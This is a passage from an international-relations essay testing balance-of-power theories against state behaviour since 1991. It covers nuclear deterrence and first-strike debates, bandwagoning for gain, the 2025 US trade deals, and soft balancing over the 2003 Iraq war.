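Even allies that wanted to move away from the United States found it hard. In Beijing, Carney obtained lower tariffs on Canadian canola oil in return for opening Canada's market to Chinese electric cars. Starmer got Chinese duties on British whisky halved, and dropped his opposition to a large new Chinese embassy in London that critics think will help China spy. The EU's deal with Mercosur soon ran into trouble in the European Parliament, where farming groups opposed it.

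About 75 percent of Canadian exports go to the United States, and Carney wants to double exports to other countries within a decade. Even if he succeeds and exports to the United States don't grow at all, the American share would still be 60 percent. Canada would be less exposed, but an American president could still do it great harm.

### How the theories did

The allies' behaviour changed within two years of a change in American intentions, while American power stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence for Walt's view that intentions matter, and the size of the American lead alone cannot easily explain it. The test is not clean, because Russia's war in Ukraine had already started European rearmament and China's growth gave allies an alternative market that they had lacked in the 1990s. The change was also smaller than Walt's January article might have led readers to expect, perhaps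 because Russia still frightens Europe more than the United States does. A stronger test would come if Russia became less dangerous while Washington kept demanding allied territory. If the Europeans still did nothing to check American power, that would be strong evidence against Walt's theory.

Ikenberry's argument fits the allies' behavior better than America's. Open politics gave the allies warning, since Trump announced most of his demands in public, but it did little to restrain him. Tabatabai and Drennan note that members of both parties in Congress tried to limit his power to threaten NATO allies but had taken no meaningful action by February 2026. The allies stayed in NATO and worked through it. The institutions seem to have bound the weaker members more than the United States, although the bargain depended on restraining the United States.

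Owen's 2001 theory implies that if liberal governments trusted the United States because it shared their values, they should trust it less when its own government turns against those values. The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" and spoke of cultivating resistance within European countries to their current direction. Liberal leaders in Europe had reason to see this as a threat to their position at home, much as Chinese leaders had long seen American talk of democracy. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who admires Trump, had less to worry about. In October 2025 the US Treasury extended a $20 billion currency swap line to Argentina to support the peso.

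American intentions did change, as neorealists had warned they could, and the allies had left themselves badly exposed. But that warning was advice for prudent states, and neorealism was supposed to predict what states would actually do. For more than thirty years, most of the allies judged the United States by its behavior at the time, and they began to seriously protect themselves against it only after it had threatened them.

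## Did nuclear weapons make a counter-coalition unnecessary?

A government that doubts American intentions can protect itself with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. The threat of retaliation makes an attack too dangerous for the United States, whatever its intentions.

Before 1945, a state with a much stronger rival had to match the rival's armies or find allies. A state with a second-strike force can lose every battle and still destroy its attacker's largest cities. Hardly any conquest is worth that loss, so the weaker state can tolerate a large gap in tanks, ships and aircraft, and it does not have to rely on allies who might desert it. If this reasoning is right, Russia and China did not need a coalition after 1991, even as the American lead grew.

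Waltz thought that even a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack. By his count in 2000, China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. (He probably overestimated the range of the second group, which is usually put at about 5,500 kilometres, well short of the American mainland.) A president who wanted to destroy them all on the ground would have to consider that China might have a few more than American intelligence knew about, and that missing them could mean losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego. Waltz therefore held that two countries reach nuclear parity once both have second-strike forces, however unequal their arsenals.

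This view fits badly with the rest of Waltz's theory. He thought China might already have nuclear parity with the United States, yet he expected it to help restore a balance of power because unchecked American power was dangerous. If a couple of dozen missiles are enough to deter the United States, it is hard to see what danger a new balance would remove.

### Craig's addition to the power gap

Campbell Craig (2009), in *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution*, used Waltz's nuclear argument to strengthen Brooks and Wohlforth's, which had left out nuclear weapons. Craig says in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024) that even a small arsenal can deter American coercion and attack. A rival with such an arsenal has less to gain from matching American conventional forces, and a struggle for supremacy could end in a war that destroyed both sides. Craig rejected Brooks and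 Wohlforth's advice that the United States keep its lead indefinitely, because the danger of nuclear war would remain. He thought only a world state could remove that danger.

Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, applies the idea to the Soviet collapse, arguing that Moscow could give up its empire peacefully because its remaining arsenal protected it from the conquest that earlier losers had faced. The arsenal probably made the retreat easier, but it does not explain the timing, since the Soviet Union had had a secure arsenal since the 1960s and held on to Eastern Europe for another two decades.

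John Glenn (2011), in *The flawed logic of a MAD man*, objected that Craig had reduced security to the safety of a state's own territory. States also have other interests, and Glenn expected them to keep balancing with conventional forces to protect these once some country was strong enough to do so. Russia's later behaviour supports him. Its nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, gave it little reason to fear conquest, but it still rebuilt its army and in 2022 invaded Ukraine, giving NATO's expansion as one of its reasons.

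### Monteiro's two conditions

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro developed the nuclear argument into a fuller theory. He argued that American military dominance could last, but only if the United States accommodated the economic growth of its main competitors. He summarised his reasoning in a scholarly exchange about the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015).

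Monteiro calls a state a major power if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against the strongest state. In practice, he counts the nuclear-armed states. A great power can also fight long campaigns outside its own region on a scale similar to the strongest state's, and only the United States can do that. Major powers have no security reason to match American conventional forces as long as the United States lets their economies grow and upholds the existing order in their regions without trying to change it in its own favour. If it breaks either condition, or withdraws from a region altogether, Monteiro expects the major powers there to build up their conventional forces. He thought China had remained a regional military power because the United States had met both conditions.

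Layne objected that Monteiro's argument was inconsistent, because if nuclear weapons keep a state safe, they should do so whether or not the United States tries to slow its economy. Monteiro replied that containment would threaten a state's survival in the long run. Layne has the stronger case, because Monteiro counted North Korea as a major power despite its very weak economy. If a country that poor can maintain a deterrent, China could maintain one under a great deal of economic pressure.

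Michael Beckley argued that a reliable nuclear deterrent might encourage conventional war, since a state that does not fear conquest can take more risks. He also doubted that restraint would satisfy Chinese leaders, who wanted control of Taiwan and other territory. China's military budget had grown by 170 percent in a decade while staying at about 2 percent of economic output.

Monteiro answered that this build-up was regional and that only forces able to fight far from China would end unipolarity. China has since acquired some of these forces. In 2017 it launched its second aircraft carrier and opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti. The United States made much clearer attempts to hold back China's economy only later, with tariffs in 2018 and restrictions on advanced chips in 2022. China was therefore already building long-range forces while the United States still largely accommodated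 its growth. Because these forces remain far weaker than America's, they count against Monteiro's theory but do not refute it.

### States without their own deterrent

The nuclear argument fits Russia, China and France best. Britain also has nuclear weapons, but it relies on American-made missiles, which makes its arsenal a doubtful deterrent against the United States. India began openly building an arsenal only after its 1998 tests, and it has never deployed a missile that can reach the American mainland. Its weapons protect it mainly from China and Pakistan.

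Nuclear weapons leave a serious gap in the explanation because Germany and Japan have none, yet they had more economic capacity to balance than any other second-tier power. The American nuclear guarantee protected them from Russia and China but could not protect them from the United States. Monteiro's definitions make Japan a minor power alongside Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, and he conceded that this was awkward.

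The American guarantee was also open to doubt. Waltz notes that Western Europeans had wondered since the 1950s, and the Japanese since the 1970s, whether the United States would risk its own cities to protect them. A secret Japanese foreign ministry report in 1969 advised keeping the technical and economic means to make nuclear weapons, and in 1994 Prime Minister Tsutomu Hata told parliament that Japan could make them. That ability gave Japan some insurance against losing American protection, but it does not deter an attack as well as having a bomb.

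Whether a state was an American ally predicts its response to American power after 1991 far better than whether it had nuclear weapons. Russia and China, which had them, did the most to arm against the United States, while Germany and Japan, which did not, did almost nothing. France and Britain also had nuclear weapons but behaved much more like Germany and Japan than like Russia and China. This is evidence against nuclear weapons being the main reason states did not balance, because if they were, the states that had them should have been less worried about American power than the states that did not.

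### Could an American first strike have worked?

A nuclear arsenal provides this security only if enough of it would survive an attack. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that Russia's arsenal might not meet this condition. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.) Compared with the Soviet Union in its last days, Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines, while American weapons had become more accurate. Schwarz (2006) explains in *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy* that Lieber and Press chose Russia as the hard case because a United States that could disarm Russia could presumably disarm China too.

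In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime readiness. They aimed the most accurate American warheads at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the forces that could react soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to each Russian weapon system, because Russia would have trouble detecting these. The paper reported that such an attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder to destroy.

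Lieber and Press did not think an attack was likely, and they granted that a real one would be very uncertain. The difficulty is destroying *every* weapon. If an attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each of *n* missiles, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *pⁿ*. The table gives examples.

| Missiles to destroy | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
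|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

In a real attack, the outcomes for individual missiles would be correlated. If Russian radar operators detected the attack early, hundreds of missiles might escape at once, while a strike that cut off Russia's leaders could leave many missiles intact with nobody able to order their launch. A president could not test the plan beforehand and would be risking American cities on estimates of how likely each scenario was.

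The article drew quick replies. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought in *Open to question* (2006) that Lieber and Press had relied on questionable assumptions about the condition of those forces. In Flory, Payne and colleagues' *Nuclear Exchange* (2006), the Pentagon's Peter Flory said that the essay contained so many errors that his department had to correct the record, and insisted that the United States was not deliberately seeking the ability to destroy other countries' arsenals. Podvig sided with Lieber and Press on this point in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), because a capability can exist whether or not anyone intended it. According to Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006), Russian commentators quickly dismissed the analysis and then speculated about why Lieber and Press had published it.

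If Lieber and Press were right, Russia and China lacked secure second-strike forces just when the American lead was greatest, and still did not form a military alliance. In that case, the nuclear explanation works only if their leaders believed, as Waltz did, that no president would gamble on a nearly perfect first strike. In 2006 China still had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, which suggests that its leaders either believed this or did not expect an attack.

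### Silos, missile defence and the end of New START

Lieber and Press expected American nuclear primacy to last for many years unless Russia and China made their forces larger and readier. China has since done both. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads. In 2024 it estimated more than 600 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In the summer of 2021, satellite images showed that China was building about 300 new missile silos in its northern and western deserts. Even an empty silo helps China deter an attack, because an attacker cannot safely ignore it.

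Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, forecast this reaction that June, weeks before the silos became public. They argued that China's nuclear decisions would depend entirely on what the United States did, and that China would respond if Washington threatened its ability to retaliate. But they also described China as committed to a basic deterrent, which a force of 1,000 warheads would probably exceed.

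Missile defence gives Russia and China another reason to build up their nuclear forces. A system that stops 80 percent of incoming missiles would still let through about 60 of 300, so it would be of no use against an attack that size. If an American first strike had left only two missiles, however, the same system would have a 64 percent chance of stopping both. Russian and Chinese planners therefore have to consider American defences together with American offensive weapons.

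Shortly before the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, promised to do "everything possible to counter these threats". In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as answers to the American withdrawal. Both are meant to get past missile defences, and neither would help Russia much to disarm the United States. China punished South Korean companies in 2017 after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence battery whose radar, Beijing said, could see into China. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned President Trump's plan for a much larger missile-defence system, the Golden Dome.

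New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Its expiry is weak evidence of Russian balancing, because Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if Washington did too. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals, and that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either rival on nuclear weapons. Without a treaty, each government has more reason to plan for the worst. Advances in AI could add to that pressure if they make hidden missiles and submarines easier to find.

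### Balancing or upkeep?

Avey (2023) discusses several books by scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons transformed world politics, because nuclear states have kept competing. Craig and Amadae reply that military planners may prepare to win a nuclear war while presidents do all they can to avoid one. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the United States made major concessions despite its huge nuclear superiority. States can also compete to keep their deterrents secure. If American weapons become more accurate, China needs more missiles, or better-hidden ones, to be as safe as before.

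Much of what Russia and China have built looks like upkeep of this kind. In the table, if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile, going from 20 missiles to 300 raises the chance that at least one survives from 18 to 95 percent. China's DF-26 missile is harder to explain this way. It can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can reach American bases on Guam but not the American mainland. It would be most useful for keeping American forces out of a war over Taiwan, which is a larger aim than survival.

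Building and maintaining a second-strike force still counts as balancing under the usual definition, because the state is arming itself to check a stronger one. Nuclear weapons made this internal balancing much cheaper and gave states less reason to seek allies. China would gain little nuclear protection from an alliance with Russia, which would probably be no more willing to risk its own cities for China than the United States was to risk its cities for West Germany or Japan. This helps explain why China and Russia went so long without a military alliance, though both resented American power. It does not explain why Germany and Japan, which had no deterrent of their own, chose to stay under American protection.

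## Did siding with America pay better than opposing it?

American protection saved Germany and Japan money, and some other governments had even more obvious material reasons to side with the United States. When Egypt sent troops to fight Iraq in 1990, the United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. Yemen, which then had a seat on the UN Security Council, voted against authorising the war. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and Washington cut off Yemen's aid. Incentives like these can lead a government to side with the United States even if it doesn't trust the Americans or think them unbeatable.

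### Schweller's quarrel with Walt

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that scholars had overlooked gain as a motive for joining the stronger side because of how Walt defined bandwagoning. Waltz had used the word for joining the stronger of two coalitions, but Walt used it for aligning with a state that threatens you. Walt studied states in the Middle East and Southwest Asia, all of which faced serious threats, and found that they usually balanced. Schweller accepted that finding but pointed out that a state nobody threatens cannot bandwagon in Walt's sense, so Walt's test leaves out most of the states that join the stronger side for gain. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain, not for safety from Germany.

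In Schweller's account, states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon, or join the stronger side, to make gains, so the two are not opposites. Napoleon won over Bavaria and Baden by giving them land taken from tiny German states. Hitler gave Hungary parts of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939, and Hungary soon left the League of Nations. Force works less well, because unwilling partners desert when they can. Prussia lost a third of its territory to Napoleon in 1807 and turned on him in 1813. But Bavaria also changed sides in 1813, a week before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, so rewards may keep allies loyal only while the leader is winning.

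Schweller classifies states by comparing how much they would sacrifice to gain something new with how much they would sacrifice to keep what they have. "Jackals" are dissatisfied states that follow a stronger one for a share of the spoils. "Lambs" are weak states that will sacrifice little for either purpose, and some of them join the stronger side for protection. "Lions" are satisfied great powers that will support a coalition defending the existing order even if that coalition is already the stronger side. Germany and Japan after 1991 resemble lions much more than jackals, because they liked the existing order and the strongest state was defending it.

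This largely explains why the allies did not balance, but it depends on knowing beforehand which states are satisfied. Schweller thought in 1994 that all the major powers were coming to agree on an acceptable order, so cooperation among them would probably replace balancing. He was right about Germany and Japan and wrong about Russia and China. The theory predicts nothing if an analyst decides that China was dissatisfied only after watching it arm.

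### What alignment was worth

The largest benefit for the main allies was probably lower defence spending. Japan, Germany, France and Britain together spent 1.6 percent of their output on their armed forces in 2006. West Germany had spent about 3 percent in the 1980s, even with American protection. If the four had needed to spend 3 percent without American protection, they would have paid about $167 billion more that year. The United States asked for something in return, and Japan contributed about $13 billion to the Gulf War of 1991, but that was a single payment and the saving came every year. Nobody knows what the four would have spent alone, and some of the saving came from the Soviet collapse rather than American help.

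Access to the American market was also valuable, but a state did not have to be an ally to get it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, must generally charge all other members the same tariff on a given product, so a German carmaker paid no less than one from a neutral member country. Market access gave governments a good reason to avoid becoming enemies of the United States, which imposed sanctions on states such as Iraq and Iran, but much less reason to become its allies.

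The United States had influence over who could join the WTO, because applicants must negotiate terms with the existing members and it was the most important member. Russia applied in 1993 and did not join until 2012.

Schweller reports that Walt tested whether economic and military aid won allies in the Middle East during the Cold War and found that it had little effect. Egypt's debt relief may therefore have rewarded a choice that Egypt would have made anyway, since it had its own reasons to fear a stronger Iraq.

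### Why Poland and the Baltic states wanted NATO

The enlargement of NATO looks like a rush to the stronger side. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in March 1999. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia followed in March 2004, and Albania and Croatia in 2009. Schweller's sense of bandwagoning fits these states better than Walt's, which does not apply because the United States was not threatening any of them. Schweller described the spread of liberal democracy after 1989 as a case of states joining what they took to be "the wave of the future".

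Poland and the Baltic states most wanted the protection of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Germany and the Soviet Union had divided Poland in 1939, although Britain and France had promised to defend it. The Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940, and Russian troops did not leave Estonia and Latvia until August 1994.

Applicants were willing to make concessions to join NATO, which wanted them to put their armies under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours. In September 1996 Hungary and Romania signed a treaty that confirmed their border and protected minorities, partly to improve their chances of joining. Mearsheimer had thought their dispute over Transylvania might lead to war.

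On a rival reading, these states were balancing against Russia, which was close to them, had ruled or dominated them within living memory, and might try again. Their decision to join therefore counts as bandwagoning if judged by who was strongest, but as balancing if judged by whom they feared.

The timing of later applications helps to separate the desire for protection from other motives for joining NATO. Finland and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995 but did not apply to NATO until May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although they could probably have joined much earlier. Their need for protection had grown by then, but the other benefits of membership had changed little. Slovenia had little reason to fear Russia, and in its March 2003 referendums about 90 percent of voters supported joining the EU but only 66 percent supported joining NATO.

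Poland also hoped to profit from siding with America. It sent about 200 soldiers to the 2003 invasion of Iraq and a much larger force later. Its foreign minister said openly that Polish companies wanted access to Iraqi oil, but they got very little of it. Poles needed visas to visit the United States until November 2019. Poland nonetheless remained one of America's keenest allies, which suggests that protection from Russia mattered more to it than money.

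Latvia and Lithuania are less clear cases, because they joined NATO for safety but also used it to save money. Both spent less than 1 percent of their output on defence in 2012, and neither had fighter aircraft, so other NATO members had patrolled their skies since 2004. Safety and saving money are hard to separate as motives when an alliance's protection costs a state less than defending itself would.

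Poland and the Baltic states joined NATO more to balance against Russia than to gain from siding with the United States, though gain better explains Slovenia's decision. Either way, they had no reason to join a coalition against the United States. But none of the new members was a second-tier power, so their choices do little to explain why the states that could have formed such a coalition did not.

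### China profited without becoming an ally

China, a second-tier power, gained enormously from an open American market without taking America's side. In November 1999, six months after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, it agreed with Washington on terms for joining the WTO. It joined in December 2001. Until then, Congress had debated every year whether to withdraw China's normal tariff rates, which gave Beijing a good reason to avoid a confrontation.

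American imports from China rose from about $100 billion in 2001 to $365 billion in 2010. According to Walt, China's share of world goods exports has grown from less than 1 percent in 1950 to roughly 15 percent, while the American share has fallen from 16 percent to 8.

Trade also gave China a reason to put off a larger military build-up. Suppose a country can spend 2 percent of its output on its forces and grow by 10 percent a year, or spend 4 percent, alarm its customers and grow by 7 percent. After 25 years, its economy will be twice as large if it chooses the lower spending. From then on, 2 percent of the larger economy buys more than 4 percent of the smaller one.

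China could partly do both, and in the 1990s it began building weapons to use against American forces while still trading with the United States. Its example shows why economic gain can explain a delay in balancing but doesn't explain lasting acceptance of American power well. The trade that China would have risked by opposing the United States also paid for its later build-up, and the United States lost much of its leverage as China found other customers.

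### The unequal deals of 2025

In the 1990s America's allies got protection and open markets on generous terms. The terms were much worse in 2025, so that year's trade deals are a better test of how much the allies valued alignment.

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU said it intended to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the United States would charge 15 percent on most European goods. The EU also intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028, at least $40 billion of AI chips, and more American weapons. It expected European companies to invest another $600 billion in the United States. American tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper stayed at 50 percent, according to Thompson Hine's *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025).

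Japan promised to invest $550 billion, about an eighth of its annual output, and South Korea $350 billion, nearly a fifth. Both got a 15 percent tariff instead of the 25 percent Trump had threatened. He had threatened the EU with 30 percent. All three ended up worse off than at the start of the year but better off than if Trump had carried out his threats. Schweller would call this capitulation, because he reserves "bandwagoning" for states that join willingly. It is closer to Walt's sense of the word, which he said "involves unequal exchange", except that the Europeans feared Russia more than they feared the United States.

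The promises were less firm than the figures make them seem. The framework is not legally binding, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025), and the Commission cannot order private companies to invest. Walt expects the Japanese and Korean payments to take many years and thinks they may never arrive in full. He notes that China never bought all the American goods it had promised to buy in 2020. A government that signs a bad deal under pressure may likewise hope to avoid delivering everything it promised.

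In Walt's view, the EU's leaders accepted the deal because they hoped Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. Member states gave their final approval on 25 June 2026, shortly before a deadline Trump had set, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). But in October Washington suspended its remaining aid to Ukraine, so the EU got little in return for accepting the deal.

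Some states that refused American demands did better. In July 2025 Trump put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil to make it pardon its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil refused, and in November Trump lifted some of the tariffs, which had helped raise American food prices. China controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and Trump suspended his trade war with it. But neither country relied on American troops for its defence, so they didn't have to worry about losing them.

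### When a bad deal is worth taking

An ally sides with the United States if it gains more by doing so than by refusing, even if the deal is unfair. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Trade with the United States produces a total gain of 10, which the two sides divide. American protection is worth 5 to the ally if it arrives, so a 90 percent chance of it is worth 4.5. The value of opposing the United States includes other markets and the state's own defences, minus the harm from American retaliation.

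| Situation | Ally's trade gain | Value of protection | Total from siding | Payoff from opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms, protection 90% likely | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Unequal terms, protection 90% likely | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Unequal terms, protection 30% likely | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| The same, with better alternatives | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Unequal terms, no need of protection | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

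When terms are unequal but protection is reliable, the United States takes four times as much of the trade gain as its ally, yet the ally still does more than twice as well as it would by opposing. The ally should refuse only if protection becomes doubtful and it also has a better alternative. A state that doesn't need protection can refuse much sooner, and Brazil and China didn't need it.

Neorealists would object that the ally should also worry about the gap between its gain and America's, because the United States could later use its extra wealth against the ally. In the second row the gap is 6, and an ally would refuse the deal if it counted each unit of the gap as a loss of more than about 0.6 to itself. Most allies evidently gave the gap less weight than that, which is easier to understand if they did not expect an American attack. The profit explanation therefore still relies partly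 on trust.

How much an ally gains by opposing America also depends on what other allies do. If the EU, Japan and South Korea had refused Trump's trade terms together, American companies and consumers would have suffered more, and Trump might have settled for less. But Japan agreed on 22 July 2025, the EU on 27 July and South Korea, in outline, on 30 July. Each agreement left the remaining governments with fewer partners for a joint refusal.

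In the second row, the United States could demand another 3.5 units before its ally would do better by leaving, so it would still have reason to ask for more after the ally accepted one bad deal. In July 2026 the EU was preparing to accept new American tariffs when the existing ones lapsed (Euronews, *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses*, 2026). By 1 December Washington wanted a 15 percent surcharge on European goods (Euronews, *États-Unis : Washington veut surtaxer de 15 % les produits de l’UE*, 2026). The European Parliament had secured safeguard clauses in case the United States broke its commitments (Gaveas, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, 2026), but in late November the Commission was still asking Washington to keep to the agreed 15 percent ceiling.

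## Was opposition to the Iraq War a softer form of balancing?

In early 2003, France and Germany worked openly with Russia to stop the United States from invading Iraq, even though both had good reasons to stay close to Washington. China supported them, and Turkey, a NATO member, refused to let American troops attack from its territory. None of these governments armed against the United States or offered to defend Iraq. Several scholars nonetheless thought that states had begun to balance against the United States, in a milder form than neorealists had been looking for.

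### Balancing without armies

Soft balancing means using diplomacy, institutions and economic measures, not arms or military alliances, to frustrate a stronger state. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were already using such measures to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He described four tools. A state can deny the United States the use of its territory. It can use the procedures of international institutions to delay or obstruct a war. It can strengthen its economy at America's expense, for example through trade blocs that exclude the United States, since a richer state can later afford more weapons. It can also join other states in defying Washington to signal resolve.

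Pape cared about signals because potential coalition partners mistrust one another. Governments that have cooperated on a UN vote have some evidence that they could cooperate on something more dangerous. He warned that soft balancing could prepare the way for military balancing if the Bush administration kept fighting preventive wars, wars against states that might become a danger later.

In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, from the same year, the political scientist T. V. Paul explained why the resistance was so mild. The second-tier powers did not fear conquest, because some had nuclear weapons, Washington had kept out of the separatist conflicts in Russia, China and India, and nationalism had made it very hard to occupy any country for long. They worried instead about America's readiness, after the September 2001 attacks, to overthrow governments without UN approval.

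Paul expects soft balancing under three conditions. First, the leading state's behaviour worries others but does not yet seriously threaten their independence. Second, the leading state provides security and economic benefits that they cannot easily replace, so they want to avoid a complete break. Third, it cannot easily retaliate, because their resistance is discreet or at least not military. These conditions seem right, but they held for most American allies almost continuously after 1991, so they can't explain why open opposition came in 2003 rather than in another year.

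### The second resolution

On 12 September 2002 President Bush asked the United Nations to act against Iraq for failing to disarm. France and Russia objected to a draft resolution that would have implicitly authorised war. After weeks of bargaining, the Security Council unanimously passed resolution 1441 in November. It sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq and threatened "serious consequences" if Iraq did not cooperate, but it did not mention force. The United States agreed to return to the Council for discussion before attacking, but maintained that it already had the authority it needed.

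The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported on 14 February 2003 that his teams had found no banned weapons, although Iraq had not accounted for many items. Ten days later the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its last chance. The French, German and Russian foreign ministers announced on 5 March that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass, and China took the same position the next day. No veto was needed because the United States and Britain could not find the necessary nine votes among the Council's fifteen members. They withdrew the text on 17 March and invaded three days later.

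The dispute also reached NATO. France, Germany and Belgium held up an American request for the alliance to prepare Turkey's defence, because they thought agreeing would imply that war was inevitable. The other members bypassed France in February by moving the decision to a committee on which it had no seat.

### Turkey's three missing votes

The United States wanted to send about 62,000 soldiers through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for the plan, with 19 abstentions. The motion failed by three votes because the rules required a majority of all members present.

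Pape saw the Turkish parliament's vote as a denial of territory, but *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) makes it look more like an accident. The leaders of the governing party had negotiated a deal with Washington and asked parliament to approve it. The army and the main opposition party expected the motion to pass and left the government to take the blame for an unpopular decision. Some members may not have known how abstentions would count. Turks remembered the 1991 war with Iraq as an economic disaster, and many feared that another would lead Iraq's Kurds, and then Turkey's own, to seek independence. Senior generals tried to reverse the vote, but the American advance soon made the northern route through Turkey much less important.

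### What the opposition cost Washington

Turkey's refusal forced the American army to send a division through Kuwait instead. Ships carrying the division's equipment had been waiting off the Turkish coast, and it entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen on 9 April. The invasion succeeded in three weeks without it. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, argued in 2005 that an attack from the north would have caught more of Saddam Hussein's supporters and weakened the insurgency that followed. He may have been partly right, but he also had a strong motive to blame someone else for the insurgency.

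Paul thinks the main harm to the United States was lost legitimacy, which made other countries less willing to send peacekeepers. India, for example, declined in July 2003 to send some 17,000 soldiers without a UN mandate. But India still sent no troops after the Security Council unanimously authorised a multinational force in October.

The financial cost of this opposition to the United States was clearer. Other countries paid roughly $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States, whereas in 2003 Americans paid for nearly everything. But this difference can be explained without a coalition to check American power, since governments seldom pay for a war they think unwise.

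Paul also counts resolution 1546 of June 2004 as a partial victory for the war's opponents because it returned some sovereignty to an Iraqi government. But Washington had already announced the handover date the previous November, under pressure from the insurgency and Iraq's leading Shia cleric. American commanders also kept control of security. French, German and Russian bargaining probably improved the terms, but it is hard to show that it did much more.

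### Would they have opposed a weaker America?

Brooks and Wohlforth thought that soft-balancing theorists had not established that American power caused other states to obstruct the United States. Governments obstruct one another all the time, so obstruction shows balancing only if the leading state's power caused it. Their test is whether a state would have acted the same way had the United States been weaker. If it would have, the cause was probably economic interest, regional security, disagreement about a particular policy, or domestic politics.

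Germany's behaviour fails this test. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the September 2002 election and needed to win back left-wing voters who had long opposed war. When Vice President Dick Cheney called on 26 August for preventive war against Iraq, Schröder rebuilt his campaign around opposing it. He ruled out German participation even if the UN approved the invasion, and he never spoke of balancing American power.

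Russia had money at stake. Saddam had offered the Russian company Lukoil an oil contract worth some $12 billion, and Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion. President Vladimir Putin did not commit himself until France and Germany had agreed to lead the opposition, which made it much less risky for him to join.

France is the best case for soft balancing, because President Jacques Chirac openly said he wanted a multipolar world. Paul quotes him describing the Security Council and the European Union as "counterweights to the United States". But France did not at first behave like a state trying to check American power. It discussed sending 15,000 soldiers to join the invasion if Iraq violated resolution 1441, which would have helped legitimise a larger American presence in the Persian Gulf.

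In January Chirac learned that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found. French officials then suggested that Washington skip the second resolution, in which case France would voice its disapproval and stand aside. Bush refused because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed a UN vote for domestic reasons. France had therefore tried to avoid much of the confrontation at the Security Council. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute French policy mainly to a fear that occupying Iraq would increase terrorism, and to a wish to protect the importance of the Council, where France's veto gives it a say in when the United States uses force.

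The test has two weaknesses. First, it can dismiss a real cause. If Chirac had several reasons for opposing the war, each sufficient by itself, removing any one of them would not have changed his decision, and the test would wrongly rule out all of them. Second, a much weaker United States might not have invaded Iraq at all, so there would have been no war to oppose.

Two historical comparisons avoid the second weakness. During the Vietnam War, the United States faced a rival superpower and was less dominant than in 2003, yet its major European allies refused to send troops to a war they disliked. By 1999 it was dominant and had no rival, but allies supported NATO's war with Serbia over Kosovo, and French aircraft joined the bombing even though the UN had not approved it. The allies' opinion of each war explains this pattern much better than the size of the American lead.

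### What the opponents were willing to give up

Brooks and Wohlforth also ask what a government gave up to constrain the United States, because speeches about multipolarity require very little sacrifice. The governments that opposed the war still cooperated a good deal with the United States while supposedly balancing against it.

| State | How it opposed the war | What it still did for or with the United States |
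|---|---|---|
| Germany | Refused to take part, even with UN approval | Let American forces use their German bases and guarded some of them |
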